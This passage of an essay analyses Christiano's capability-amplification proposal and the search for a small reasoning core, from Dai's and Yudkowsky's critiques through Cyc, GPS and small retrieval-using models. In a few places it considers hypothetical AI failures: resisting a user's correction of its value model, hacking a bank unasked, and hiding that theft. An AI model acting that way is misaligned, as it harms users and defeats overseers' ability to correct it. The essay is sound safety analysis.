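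A newer theorem, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), limits how much a judge has to read when the computation is done by a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's label, its claimed output and its two inputs, which takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. For a circuit with 16 million gates, 27 bits are enough.

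But the judge also needs to know what kind of gate is at that position and where its inputs come from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everybody knows the circuit. The judge reads very little because its instructions already contain the program. A lookup table that replaced the judge would need rows containing the layout of all 16 million gates, unless the layout followed some simpler rule.

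### Having the right program

All of these results show that suitable instructions exist, but they don't provide the instructions. Hubinger's proof starts from a Turing machine that solves the problem and has people follow its rules, and the debate theorem lets us choose a different judge for each problem. Similarly, perfect play in chess leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so one of three single-row tables gives the correct outcome, but nobody knows which one.

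A universal machine needs a program to do anything useful. For copies of a low-bandwidth overseer, that program could be in the table from the start, as the multiplication rows are. A table with 10^8 rows and 27-bit responses can hold about 340 megabytes, which is plenty for arithmetic. The person who sets the task could also supply the program, but then that person has already solved the harder part of the problem.

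Outside data is a more promising source of methods. A chemistry textbook contains many, but they are written in ordinary sentences that a Turing machine can't execute, so the table would need rows for turning those sentences into steps, a few words at a time. Copies could also search by trying candidate programs one after another. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates, so there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and the table must still have a way to recognise a good one. Christiano's hope for a small core of reasoning depends on data and search, because the core would not contain the methods of chemistry.

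Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, faced a practical version of this problem in the 1790s, when the revolutionary government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. He divided his staff into three groups. About half a dozen mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. Seven or eight trained calculators turned the formulas into starting values and prepared the worksheets. Sixty to eighty people filled in the sheets by adding and subtracting. According to the traditional account, many of them were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers in the Revolution.

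The method works because logarithms change regularly. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and the logarithm of 1,001 is 0.0004340775 larger. Each later increase is smaller than the one before by about 0.0000004335. A worker with these numbers subtracts the second from the first to get the next increase, 0.0004336440, and adds it to the logarithm of 1,001 to get 3.0008677215 for 1,002. Repeating the two operations gives 3.00130093 for 1,003, which is correct to eight decimal places. The error then slowly builds up, so the planners had to supply corrections and new starting values at intervals.

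Charles Babbage, who later designed mechanical computers, described the project in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He wrote that nine-tenths of the third group knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. About 500 rows for addition and a similar set for subtraction could have done their job.

De Prony's project supports Christiano's proposal up to a point, because it shows that a good plan can turn a great deal of skilled work into routine steps. But the workers could not have learned from adding which formula to use, how many corrections it needed or how far they could continue before the error became too large. In HCH, the planners and the workers are copies of the same overseer, so a lookup table that replaces the overseer has to do the kind of planning Legendre did as well as the hairdressers'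 routine work. Planning might also split into small steps, but de Prony didn't test that, since he left it to the mathematicians.

### A reply for every possible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up everything it says in a table. Programmers write down every conversation of a certain length in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for a person until the conversation exceeded that length. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers worked out every reply beforehand, and that sensible behaviour alone therefore doesn't prove intelligence.

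The same objection might seem to apply to Christiano's lookup table, but the two tables grow in completely different ways. Suppose that a person can type any of N messages at each turn. Block's machine needs a separate row for every sequence of messages so far. For a conversation with k turns, the number of rows is

N + N² + … + N^k,

which is roughly N^k. If N is 10^8, the size of Christiano's shorter list, the comparison looks like this:

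| Turns | Rows in Block's table | Rows in a reusable table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^8 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10^16 | 10^8 |
| 5 | 10^40 | 10^8 |
| 10 | 10^80 | 10^8 |

After ten short messages, Block's table has about as many rows as there are atoms in the observable universe. A full hour requires far more rows. Someone who types 1,200 words in that time produces about 6,600 characters. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, there are about 2^6,600, or about 10^2,000, ordinary texts of that length.

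The reusable table stays the same size because the conversation is kept in storage. Copies read parts of the conversation as needed, and the same row can be used in any number of conversations. Longer tasks need more calls and more storage, but no more rows. The single-digit rows for multiplication save space in the same way.

This saving is possible only if a compact method can produce the replies. There are so many ways to fill Block's ten-turn table that a 340-megabyte table could reproduce almost none of them without a vast program in storage. Sensible human conversation must be an exception, since people manage it without remembering every possible conversation. But a human brain has at least 10^14 connections between its cells, so people's ability to talk doesn't show that a method for doing so would fit into 10^8 short rows.

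## General reasoning moves or a whole worldview

Christiano hopes that the table can leave out most of what a person knows. It would contain general reasoning moves, which the copies would use to get knowledge from books, data and human experts. For a hard problem in mathematics, copies could list possible approaches, identify the problem's main features, and check whether anyone has solved a problem with similar features. Moves like these would make up the small core for reasoning that he hopes exists.

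People who make such moves also rely on a worldview of unstated background knowledge, concepts and judgement. Someone who knows no mathematics, for example, can't tell which features of a mathematical problem matter. If most moves depend on this worldview, the table has to contain it too, and the table may then be far too large for anyone to write or check.

### Whether a core exists

Christiano argues that some core exists if people are universal, meaning that enough copies of a person with enough time could reach any level of ability. In that case, all the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime, with that person's response to each, form a core. This list is finite but impractically long. How small a core can be is an open question, and Christiano thinks that finding a small one will take a better understanding of intelligence.

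The premise is open to doubt too. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Alex Zhu wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, reports that Christiano doesn't consider chimpanzees universal but does consider most people universal once they pass some level of intelligence. Zhu defends this with a calculation about Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers that went without a proof for more than 350 years. Someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could perhaps prove it in 2,000 years, because people with lower IQs did most of the historical work. Zhu then supposes that a person needs 100 years to make the progress that someone with 20 more IQ points makes in one. At that rate, a person with an IQ of 120 would need

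2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

The weak point is the exchange rate between IQ and time. Three more steps would give someone with an IQ of 60 a proof after 2 × 10^15 years, and if the rate kept holding, chimpanzees would eventually find one too. Christiano thinks they never would, so the rate must fail at some point, and the calculation doesn't show that this point is below an IQ of 120. The person in the example also remembers two billion years of work, while a low-bandwidth overseer has to find everything in storage.

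The small tables that can run any program don't count as cores, because somebody has to supply the program and the overseers would be carrying out reasoning they couldn't follow. A core has to find its own methods, through steps that overseers can judge. Nobody has shown that a small core exists.

Christiano expects the core to contain something more like a method for settling philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational choice is correct, than answers to them. The method would do what people do when they work on such questions. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders compares this to designing an algorithm, far too large to run, that would produce standards for a good theory of choice, a range of candidate theories, and a starting estimate of how likely each one is. High-bandwidth overseers could postpone much of this work, because a competent person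 with a good summary of a decision might choose well enough without an explicit theory. A low-bandwidth system never has such a person to ask.

Christiano thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it uses an explicit core that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it uses a messy core learned from people. An explicit core would be easier to analyse and check. With a messy core, researchers would collect people's responses to small queries without knowing which responses matter or why.

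### Who fills in the table

In one of Saunders's scenarios, an AI safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million queries that it believes capture all human reasoning. For each query, the team writes the subquestions to ask and simple code that combines the replies. If each query needs ten minutes of thought, the work would take 10,000 people one year.

In another scenario, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions. Bob, a hired worker, studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. Saunders regards Bob as a compressed lookup table, needed only because the full table would be too long to write. The same is true of a translator, who can handle any ten-word sentence although nobody could list them all.

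Saunders contrasts these scenarios with a more familiar picture, in which Bob is a sensible stranger who splits questions as he sees fit. He thinks Bob's good intentions are not enough reason to trust such a group, because it could accidentally hand control to an unsafe process. In Christiano's example of such an accident, an overseer asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. A system that simply does whatever its description of someone's values recommends may have a reason to stop that person from correcting the description, even though both questions look harmless. Christiano would instead ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to learn more and to accept correction.

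Saunders had trouble with this example, and so did Wei Dai, a cryptographer who became one of the proposal's most persistent critics. Dai guessed that more than 80% of other readers had misunderstood it too. So choosing the right subquestion takes specialist knowledge, and specialists can misread two short questions even with an essay for context.

Dai objected that so much preparation would require Alice's team to notice and solve every serious problem of reasoning before building the system, and avoiding that work was one of the attractions of learning from human reasoning. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that a table can hold far more detail than a formal theory. The team could add versions of each question with typing errors, or a thousand extra questions that check whether something has gone wrong. Bob could also recognise a typing error without a rule for it, though a query of a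 few words gives him little to notice.

The manual makes the size of the core hard to judge, because Bob has decades of experience and the manual doesn't have to explain anything he already knows. If 200 pages turned out to be enough for him, that would only show that 200 pages can guide someone who already has a worldview. Recording his responses, as Ought's Patchwork program does, would be a better test, because researchers could see whether the number of different queries levels off as Bob moves on to new subjects.

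### Knowledge that people cannot inspect

Dai's main objection concerns the abilities people use to split up a request. They have to understand what the other person means, try to be helpful, and know how to do the task. Dai argues that people can't inspect much of the knowledge behind these abilities. It may be like the knowledge in the deep layers of a neural network, which is used only when the network gets the kind of input it learned from. Similarly, a translator may need to see the whole sentence. People learned to interpret requests by hearing whole requests from particular people in particular situations, so an overseer who sees only fragments can't use much of that knowledge.

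Suppose someone writes, "Clear my diary for Friday, I'm having an operation." A human assistant would move the meetings and leave the operation alone, probably without noticing another possible meaning. In a low-bandwidth system, one copy might see "Clear [a] for [b]" and ask others to delete every entry in [a] with the date [b]. The operation's entry would be deleted along with the meetings, although every copy acted reasonably on what it saw. Dai points out that people with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous. The system would therefore take requests too literally without realising it.

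A general move could catch this mistake. Before deleting an entry, a copy could ask, "Would the person who wrote [request] object to losing [entry]?" But the copy that answers has to know that the operation is the reason for clearing the day, and that people rarely want to cancel the thing they are making room for. Asking the question leads copies to look for knowledge about people, but they still have to find it in the table or outside it.

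Dai also tried to describe what he does when he is being helpful. He builds a picture of the user from all the available information and what he knows about people in general, then uses it to work out what the request means. He then looks for an action that balances the request as stated against the user's morals and values and, most importantly, keeps the user in control. He can't access much of the information, procedure or judgement behind this through introspection, so he couldn't just write it down as rows.

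Christiano accepts that copies lose abilities when they are limited to small queries. He expects them to recover many of these abilities from outside sources, including human experts, and to keep the results in storage, where they need no rows. Dai objects that if low-level copies do little more than carry out literal instructions, it isn't clear why they would learn about people any better than ordinary machine learning does. He also argues that consulting experts brings back the original security problem. A long conversation could corrupt an expert, who would then teach the system corrupted ideas, while a short one might not convey enough.

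Old books and recordings avoid part of the second objection, because nothing the system does can corrupt a book from 1950, but copies still have to read it a few words at a time. Dai and Christiano both think that people have the necessary knowledge. Up to this point, they disagree mainly about how much of it the rows must contain before copies can find the rest.

### Why not write the program directly?

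Saunders suggested that long preparation could make up for each overseer seeing only a small part of a question. Researchers could train overseers in AI safety, give them a checklist of ways that a question can mislead when split up, and test them on awkward queries beforehand. Dai answered that people who can't use their own understanding of others, and instead model the user by following such instructions, are just "human transistors". If researchers can write instructions that detailed, they could give them to a computer instead.

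As a counterexample, Saunders proposed a query about a word that may have several meanings. The overseer sees the word, with pointers in place of the rest of the sentence. A person can list the meanings from memory and ask a new question about each one. A program would need a dictionary, and compiling one takes much more work than preparing a person for this task. Dai replied that dictionaries already exist and aren't very expensive to produce. The example shows that a person can contribute to a tiny query, but the contribution is vocabulary, which belongs to the worldview. The example supports having a person in the system more than it supports a small core.

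Christiano gave two reasons to use amplification even with a nearly mechanical overseer. He considered the more important one to be that researchers might find an algorithm that works but is exponentially slow, so nobody could run it in full. Repeated amplification and distillation could turn it into something fast enough to compete. His other reason was that people answering small queries can still express far more than programmers can write by hand.

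Dai pointed out that the first reason needs only the slow algorithm and no human overseer, and that some other method of approximation might work just as well. Christiano agreed that another method would be fine if it could compete with the best machine learning, but he didn't know of one. He thought that if amplification works, there was about a 50% chance that researchers would write the program directly, as Dai suggested, and use amplification to make it fast.

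Christiano also conceded that a small core can't reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He hopes for a core that starts out poor at this and improves as copies have more computation and more data. It should get better at modelling the user, noticing ambiguity, and judging when asking the user a question is worthwhile. It must never start working against the user's control as it grows. He expects that a few rounds of amplification won't be enough and that the core will probably have to gather information from the world.

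The system would have to store these improvements outside the table. Christiano describes a user model as a large tree of messages. One message might record that in situations like [x] the user mostly cares about [y], but that this could change if the system could influence [z]. Each bracketed term points to further messages, so the model of a single user could be larger than the table. The model would be informal and incomplete at first. Christiano compares this to people, who also have only rough ideas of what they value and refine them over time.

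Dai replied that people have expectations about human values, partly inherited and partly learned over a lifetime, and revise them by some process that nobody understands, and that the few rows that a team improvised for the same purpose might work much worse. So Christiano and Dai agree that a small table would have no common sense to start with, but they disagree about whether it could acquire any.

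### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained his doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky had asked what a large group of overseers would look like before distillation. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody having a picture of the whole. Yudkowsky called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

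The name refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room gives sensible replies in Chinese. Searle used this to argue that running a program isn't the same as understanding. Yudkowsky accepts that the whole room might understand Chinese, but notes that the man still couldn't use Chinese to order the food he likes. Similarly, kind and careful overseers can't steer a plan that only the group as a whole understands.

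Christiano answers that a system becomes dangerous when something inside it searches for results the user wouldn't want, not merely because its parts lack the full picture. He hopes to start with overseers who don't do this and combine them in ways that don't introduce such a search. He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties, but didn't see why they should be as hard as solving the whole problem from scratch.

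Yudkowsky also doubted that the group would be capable enough. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, learn fast enough to reach algebra within a day, and then disappear. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings to reduce its errors. This method uses information about how the slope of the error changes as the settings change, which can be arranged in a grid called the Hessian. For a network with a million settings, the grid would have 10^12 entries, so the method never writes it out and only computes the results of multiplying it by particular lists of numbers.

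Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no everyday equivalent. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but no comparison explains Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. The workers could succeed by running a Turing machine that contains a more intelligent program, but Yudkowsky rules this out because they would understand the program no better than the man in the Chinese room understands Chinese.

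Christiano thinks that anything people can state formally, including calculus, can be divided among many short-lived workers. He also thinks intuition mainly helps people get faster to conclusions they could reach by formal steps, and distillation is supposed to recover that speed. Even if he is right, this only explains how the workers could use calculus once somebody had stated it, and they would first have to invent it.

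Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether a core exists at all, and a comparison with Go shows where they differ. Yudkowsky describes a network that plays somewhat better if it runs for longer but, unlike AlphaGo Zero, is never trained on who won. Training it on the output of its longer runs improves it only as far as its own evaluations allow, and those may stop improving. In his comparison, a group of overseers is in the same position. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like, but he expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had little time. Yudkowsky isn't sure that workers with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel.

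A commenter on the essay accepted that 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, could probably replace one scientist with a year. He was much less confident about ten million scientists with ten minutes each, who have about 190 years between them but might not match one scientist with a week. Someone with a week can spend a day or two catching up on what others have found and still add to it, but ten minutes isn't enough even to catch up. Christiano replied that the knowledge can be divided as well as the work. One worker can refer to the theory that satisfies both [A] and [B] while others handle [A] and [B]. Christiano couldn't see how the objection would apply to scientists with a week each, but he could imagine someone raising it about low-bandwidth overseers, who each receive fewer than 100 bits.

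Zhu's FAQ compares overseers with shared storage to ants, whose colony does things that no single ant plans. Zhu was unsure how this would work in detail. The FAQ lists as an open problem whether people can safely split up every task they care about without in effect building a more intelligent system in which people act as transistors.

Christiano thought experiments could settle the matter. In the same discussion, he said there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break problems like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within one or two years. When asked two years later, he said he didn't think these had appeared. He said work on easier physics problems was going reasonably well but much more slowly than he had hoped, and that another year without much improvement should count as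 further evidence against his view. The delay is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although slow progress by a few researchers can have many other causes.

### The time before the system is useful

Even a core that eventually learns everything it needs would lack some of that knowledge at first. In Dai's example, a user asks the system to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without leaving a trace because it hasn't learned that the user would find this wrong. Until it understands people better, it must either refuse most requests or risk such mistakes. A rival trained by ordinary methods might become useful much sooner.

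Christiano regards the bank robbery as a failure of competence that a system could probably learn to avoid early on and that the user could recover from. He thinks it would be much worse if the system hid the theft because it expected the user to object. He also doubts that the system would be especially bad at understanding people by the time it reached human ability overall. He thinks its understanding of people depends more on the network's capacity and what it has practised predicting than on how its first overseers worked.

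Dai had raised a similar worry earlier, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. In a black-box design, an AI would settle philosophical questions by a process its builders don't understand, and Dai counted an early proposal of Christiano's among these designs. Such an AI seems to need superhuman power before it can settle these questions, so nobody can test it safely, and it's unclear what would prevent a disaster in the meantime. Dai thought a design whose method its builders understood might be the most promising. An explicit core would be such a design, whereas a messy core learned from people would share some of the black-box designs' problems.

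The subtasks can also be harder to learn than the task itself. A neural network might learn to predict some property of a molecule from examples alone. Overseers who split the question into steps would have to simulate the molecule with quantum mechanics or, if the table contained no physics, discover quantum mechanics first. The distilled model would then have to learn all that too. Christiano agrees that the full set of subtasks mustn't be much harder to learn than the original task. He says the system could skip quantum mechanics and use whatever regularity the neural network would have found, provided someone can separately show that using it is safe. That might keep the system fast, but part of its ability would then be a pattern that nobody had broken down into reasoning moves.

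*Paul's research agenda FAQ* offers a way to shorten the wait. Zhu says people should picture each box of HCH as containing something like an assistant that has learned from all of Wikipedia, rather than a human. The assistant could combine what it knows to answer new questions about the physical world and social life, so it would have a good chance of knowing why the operation should stay in the diary. But it would have much of a worldview before the first question arrived, and a table replacing it would need rows for every part of that worldview its answers drew on.

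## Attempts to separate reasoning from knowledge

Programmers have built some systems with general reasoning methods and very little knowledge, and others with simple reasoning methods and an enormous amount of knowledge. Researchers are now trying to train small networks that reason well and look up the facts they need. None of these systems operates through queries of a few words, but they give some idea of how much a reasoner can do when most of the knowledge is stored outside it.

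### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted a program that would use the same method for every problem. They called it the General Problem Solver, or GPS. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), dated 30 December, first described it. GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation can't be applied yet, GPS sets a new subgoal of making it applicable.

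One of its puzzles was to turn the logical expression "R, and not-P implies Q" into "Q or P, and R". *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the program's record of its work, which comes down to three useful steps:

| Expression | Difference from the goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | The left part has "implies" instead of "or" | Replace "not-P implies Q" with "P or Q" |
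| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

GPS generated sixteen goals along the way. At one point it tried a rule that didn't fit an expression containing "implies", and dropped the rule because making it fit was no easier than its current subgoal.

By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and simple integrals. The method stayed the same, but for each kind of task a person had to describe the objects and operations, and usually also supply a table listing which operations reduce which differences. This lookup table contains much of the skill. Whoever filled it in for logic had already decided that the order of the parts matters and that swapping them corrects a wrong order. GPS therefore supports the idea that a few general moves can organise many kinds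 of work, but people had already picked out the features that mattered.

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, came to the opposite view through his work on programs at Stanford. One of them, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements, and it improved mainly when chemists added more knowledge of chemistry. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mostly from the knowledge it contains, and much less from its method of inference.

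MYCIN, a later Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using about 500 rules that doctors had helped to write. Its developers then took out the medical rules and kept the rest under the name EMYCIN, for "Empty MYCIN". Other teams put in new rules, for example to interpret tests of lung function. EMYCIN separated reasoning from knowledge about as cleanly as anyone has, and the reasoning part was small and reusable. But it couldn't diagnose anything until somebody supplied rules, and each set covered only one narrow subject.

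### Writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat tried to supply the rules for everything. His earlier programs had used general rules of thumb to search for mathematical ideas, and they made promising discoveries at first but soon ran out of them. He decided that the programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write it down by hand in formal logic. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his team wrote: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

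In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. It had about a million assertions by 1994 and eventually around 30 million. The work took some 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million. Cyc is the closest anyone has come to writing Christiano's table by hand. Its staff spent a little under seven minutes on each assertion, compared with ten minutes per query in Saunders's scenario, and wrote almost a third as many entries as Alice's team would.

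*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an account in which Lenat predicted that once people had written enough knowledge into Cyc, it would learn the rest by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. This resembles Christiano's hope for his core. Lenat kept predicting this breakthrough, but it never came.

Opinions about Cyc differ. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for commercial use. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make AI work by handling explicit statements, and regrets that few people in the field now know of the project. Liu's *Cyc*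 is much harsher and finds no evidence of general intelligence after forty years. Liu also blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well Cyc worked.

Cyc's failure doesn't show that Christiano's table would fail, because Cyc's entries are statements in formal logic, while the table's rows are responses, many of which would send copies to look for something. Lenat's examples raise a more specific difficulty for the table. He thought that nobody was likely to print such facts, even in a children's encyclopedia, because readers already know them. If he was right, a copy that looked for them in a library would find nothing.

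Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, so the text must contain that information in some form, spread thinly over a huge number of sentences about other things. A story in which someone cuts a sandwich in half and shares it contains a little evidence about sandwiches. Copies who read a few words at a time would have to collect and combine such evidence, and Cyc's 30 million assertions don't include a working method for doing so.

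### A core that looks facts up

*CORE* (2025) proposes giving a language model about forty fixed "cognitive operators", which encode how to reason but contain no knowledge of any subject. The list would be short enough for anyone to read. However, an unchanged language model carries out the operators and supplies everything they work on, so the proposal separates the names of the reasoning steps from knowledge more than it separates the reasoning itself from knowledge.

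Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, wants to separate reasoning from knowledge inside the model. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, he explains that training on internet text gives a model both facts and methods for solving problems. He thinks the facts may even hold models back by leading them to rely on memory when they should reason. He would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and detect when it needs to look something up.

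Karpathy guessed that in twenty years, a core with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could hold a very good conversation. The largest current models have around a thousand times as many. Patel suggested that the core might be far smaller, but Karpathy replied that it should keep some basic knowledge, because a model can't reason internally if it has to look everything up.

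Christiano's core for reasoning is a set of responses that people can inspect, whereas Karpathy's would be an ordinary neural network that reads long passages at once. Both ideas require reasoning to still work after most knowledge is removed. Karpathy sees an obstacle in the training data. In a comment quoted in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy*, he says that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge, so models have to get larger before they can get smaller. The large models would rewrite the data so that small ones can learn mainly the thinking from it.

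Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that anyone will fully separate reasoning from knowledge. People learn a method of reasoning from concrete cases and only later apply it more generally, so removing the cases might remove the method too. He also cites research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, but more abstract patterns such as "animal" or "pet" in a larger one. If good reasoning needs such concepts, a small reasoning core might not have room for them. However, he notes that a recent model with three billion parameters scores about 65% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while GPT-3 scored about 44% with what were probably 175 billion. MMLU rewards knowledge as well as reasoning, so the improvement shows that small models have become better at both.

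### Small models with something to read

Chan, Nanni and colleagues tested a small reasoner combined with a library in *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (2025). The library was about a thousand pages on medical conditions from Britain's National Health Service. The models read artificial patients' descriptions of their symptoms and had to name the condition. In some trials, the models also received summaries of the five pages that a search program ranked as most similar to the description. The researchers trained small models for this task on 2,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

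| Model | Correct condition without pages | With five pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 44% | 56% |
| Specially trained model, 1.5 billion parameters | not tested | 53% |

When given the pages, a model about 450 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1 came within three percentage points of it. This supports the cognitive core less strongly than it appears to, because most of the accuracy came from the search program. The right page was among the five in 76% of cases, which limited every model's score, and it came first in 51%. Always naming the first result would therefore have been almost as accurate as using the small model, and only five points less accurate than using DeepSeek-R1.

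The models also had to choose what the patient should do, such as look after themselves or go to hospital, and the pages made little difference to these choices. Qwen2.5 went from 46% to 50% and o3-mini from 54% to 56%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each fell by two percentage points. The pages were apparently less useful for judging how seriously to take a particular patient's complaint than for identifying the illness.

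Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on general factual questions and found that they often can't use a text at all. In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters received a passage containing the answer for each question it couldn't answer from memory, and it got only 14.6% of these questions right. More generous marking would raise this to about 21%. Adding a passage also made the model fail on 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without one.

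The first of these results is less damning than it looks, because some of the passages may have contained the words of the correct answer without supporting it. Pandey chose passages by searching for those words in a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia. If the answer was a year, a passage that mentioned the year in some other connection could qualify, and a careful reader would have ignored it. The loss of answers that the model already knew is harder to excuse. In a smaller test, telling a model with 3 billion parameters that it could ignore unhelpful text hardly improved its score.

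Pandey's models had general training in following instructions but none in using retrieved passages. Several came from the Qwen2.5 family, which Chan and colleagues also started from, so the ability to use a text seems to depend on training as well as size. Results in *Jan-nano Technical Report* (2025) also suggest this. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model with web search scored 59.2%. Models of that size trained to use search scored up to 83.2%, compared with 78.2% for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model with a different search set-up.

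Together these results support a modest version of Karpathy's idea. A small model can replace much of its factual memory with a library if it is trained to use one. But it still contains a language and much everyday knowledge, and in the medical experiment it learned from a far larger model how to reason about symptoms. With the same five pages, a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on other subjects, scored 49%, four percentage points below the specialised model with 1.5 billion.

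### Tiny networks and grid puzzles

Some attempts leave out language altogether. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles with small grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a network with only 7 million parameters on such puzzles from scratch. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the paper won first place among the competition's papers.

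Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model stores the question, its current answer, and a block of numbers for intermediate work. A two-layer network updates these numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and then starts again. In the Sudoku version, each cycle has six updates and one revision. Three cycles make up a pass, and the model makes up to sixteen passes, so the same network runs up to 336 times on one puzzle. This resembles looking up answers in a fixed table over and over, although each lookup takes in the whole grid.

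*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merged the answer and the scratch paper into a single store. Some parts of the store change more slowly than others, and only the slow parts determine the answer. The scores below are for up to two attempts at each puzzle, and ARC-AGI-2 is the harder set.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
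| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simpler version (2026) | 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Special system using Grok-4 (2025) | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The results for large models are from 2025. Large models have improved a great deal since then, and tiny ones more slowly. Glass and colleagues mention another small model that reaches 53.8% and 16.0% with a single attempt, but it has twice as many layers and trains for twice as long.

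The figure of 7 million parameters also excludes the puzzle labels. During training, every variant of every puzzle gets its own label of 512 learned numbers, stored in a lookup table separate from the network. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 variants of each, the table for the easier set could hold about 490 million numbers, seventy times as many as the network has.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that the reasoner doesn't work without this table. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones and left the grids unchanged, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that each label works like a stored program for one puzzle, which the network runs, although they didn't look inside the network to check. The network learns a label by training on that puzzle's examples, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without training on it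 first.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that long reasoning contributed little. The network solved 38.25% of the puzzles after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its last. Taking a vote among the answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle mattered more, since accuracy without the vote was 29.25%.

On very hard Sudokus, by contrast, more steps helped. The simpler version solved 85.1% of them with half its normal number of steps, 91.2% with the normal number, and 96.7% with four times as many. The rules of Sudoku never change, so a network that has learned a good way of applying them can benefit from applying them again, whereas in ARC-AGI the solver first has to find the rule. Small fixed machinery seems to do a lot once it has the right program, as the multiplication table did, but the tiny models needed a separate round of learning to get a program for each new ARC-AGI puzzle.

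### Comparing sizes

If each response in the table can hold 100 bits, 10^8 rows can hold 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. For comparison, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on facts about invented people in 2024 and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact often enough. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

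| Store | Capacity in bits | Equivalent rows of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny network, 7 million parameters | 14 to 25 million | 140,000 to 250,000 |
| Karpathy's core, 1 billion | 2 to 3.6 billion | 20 to 36 million |
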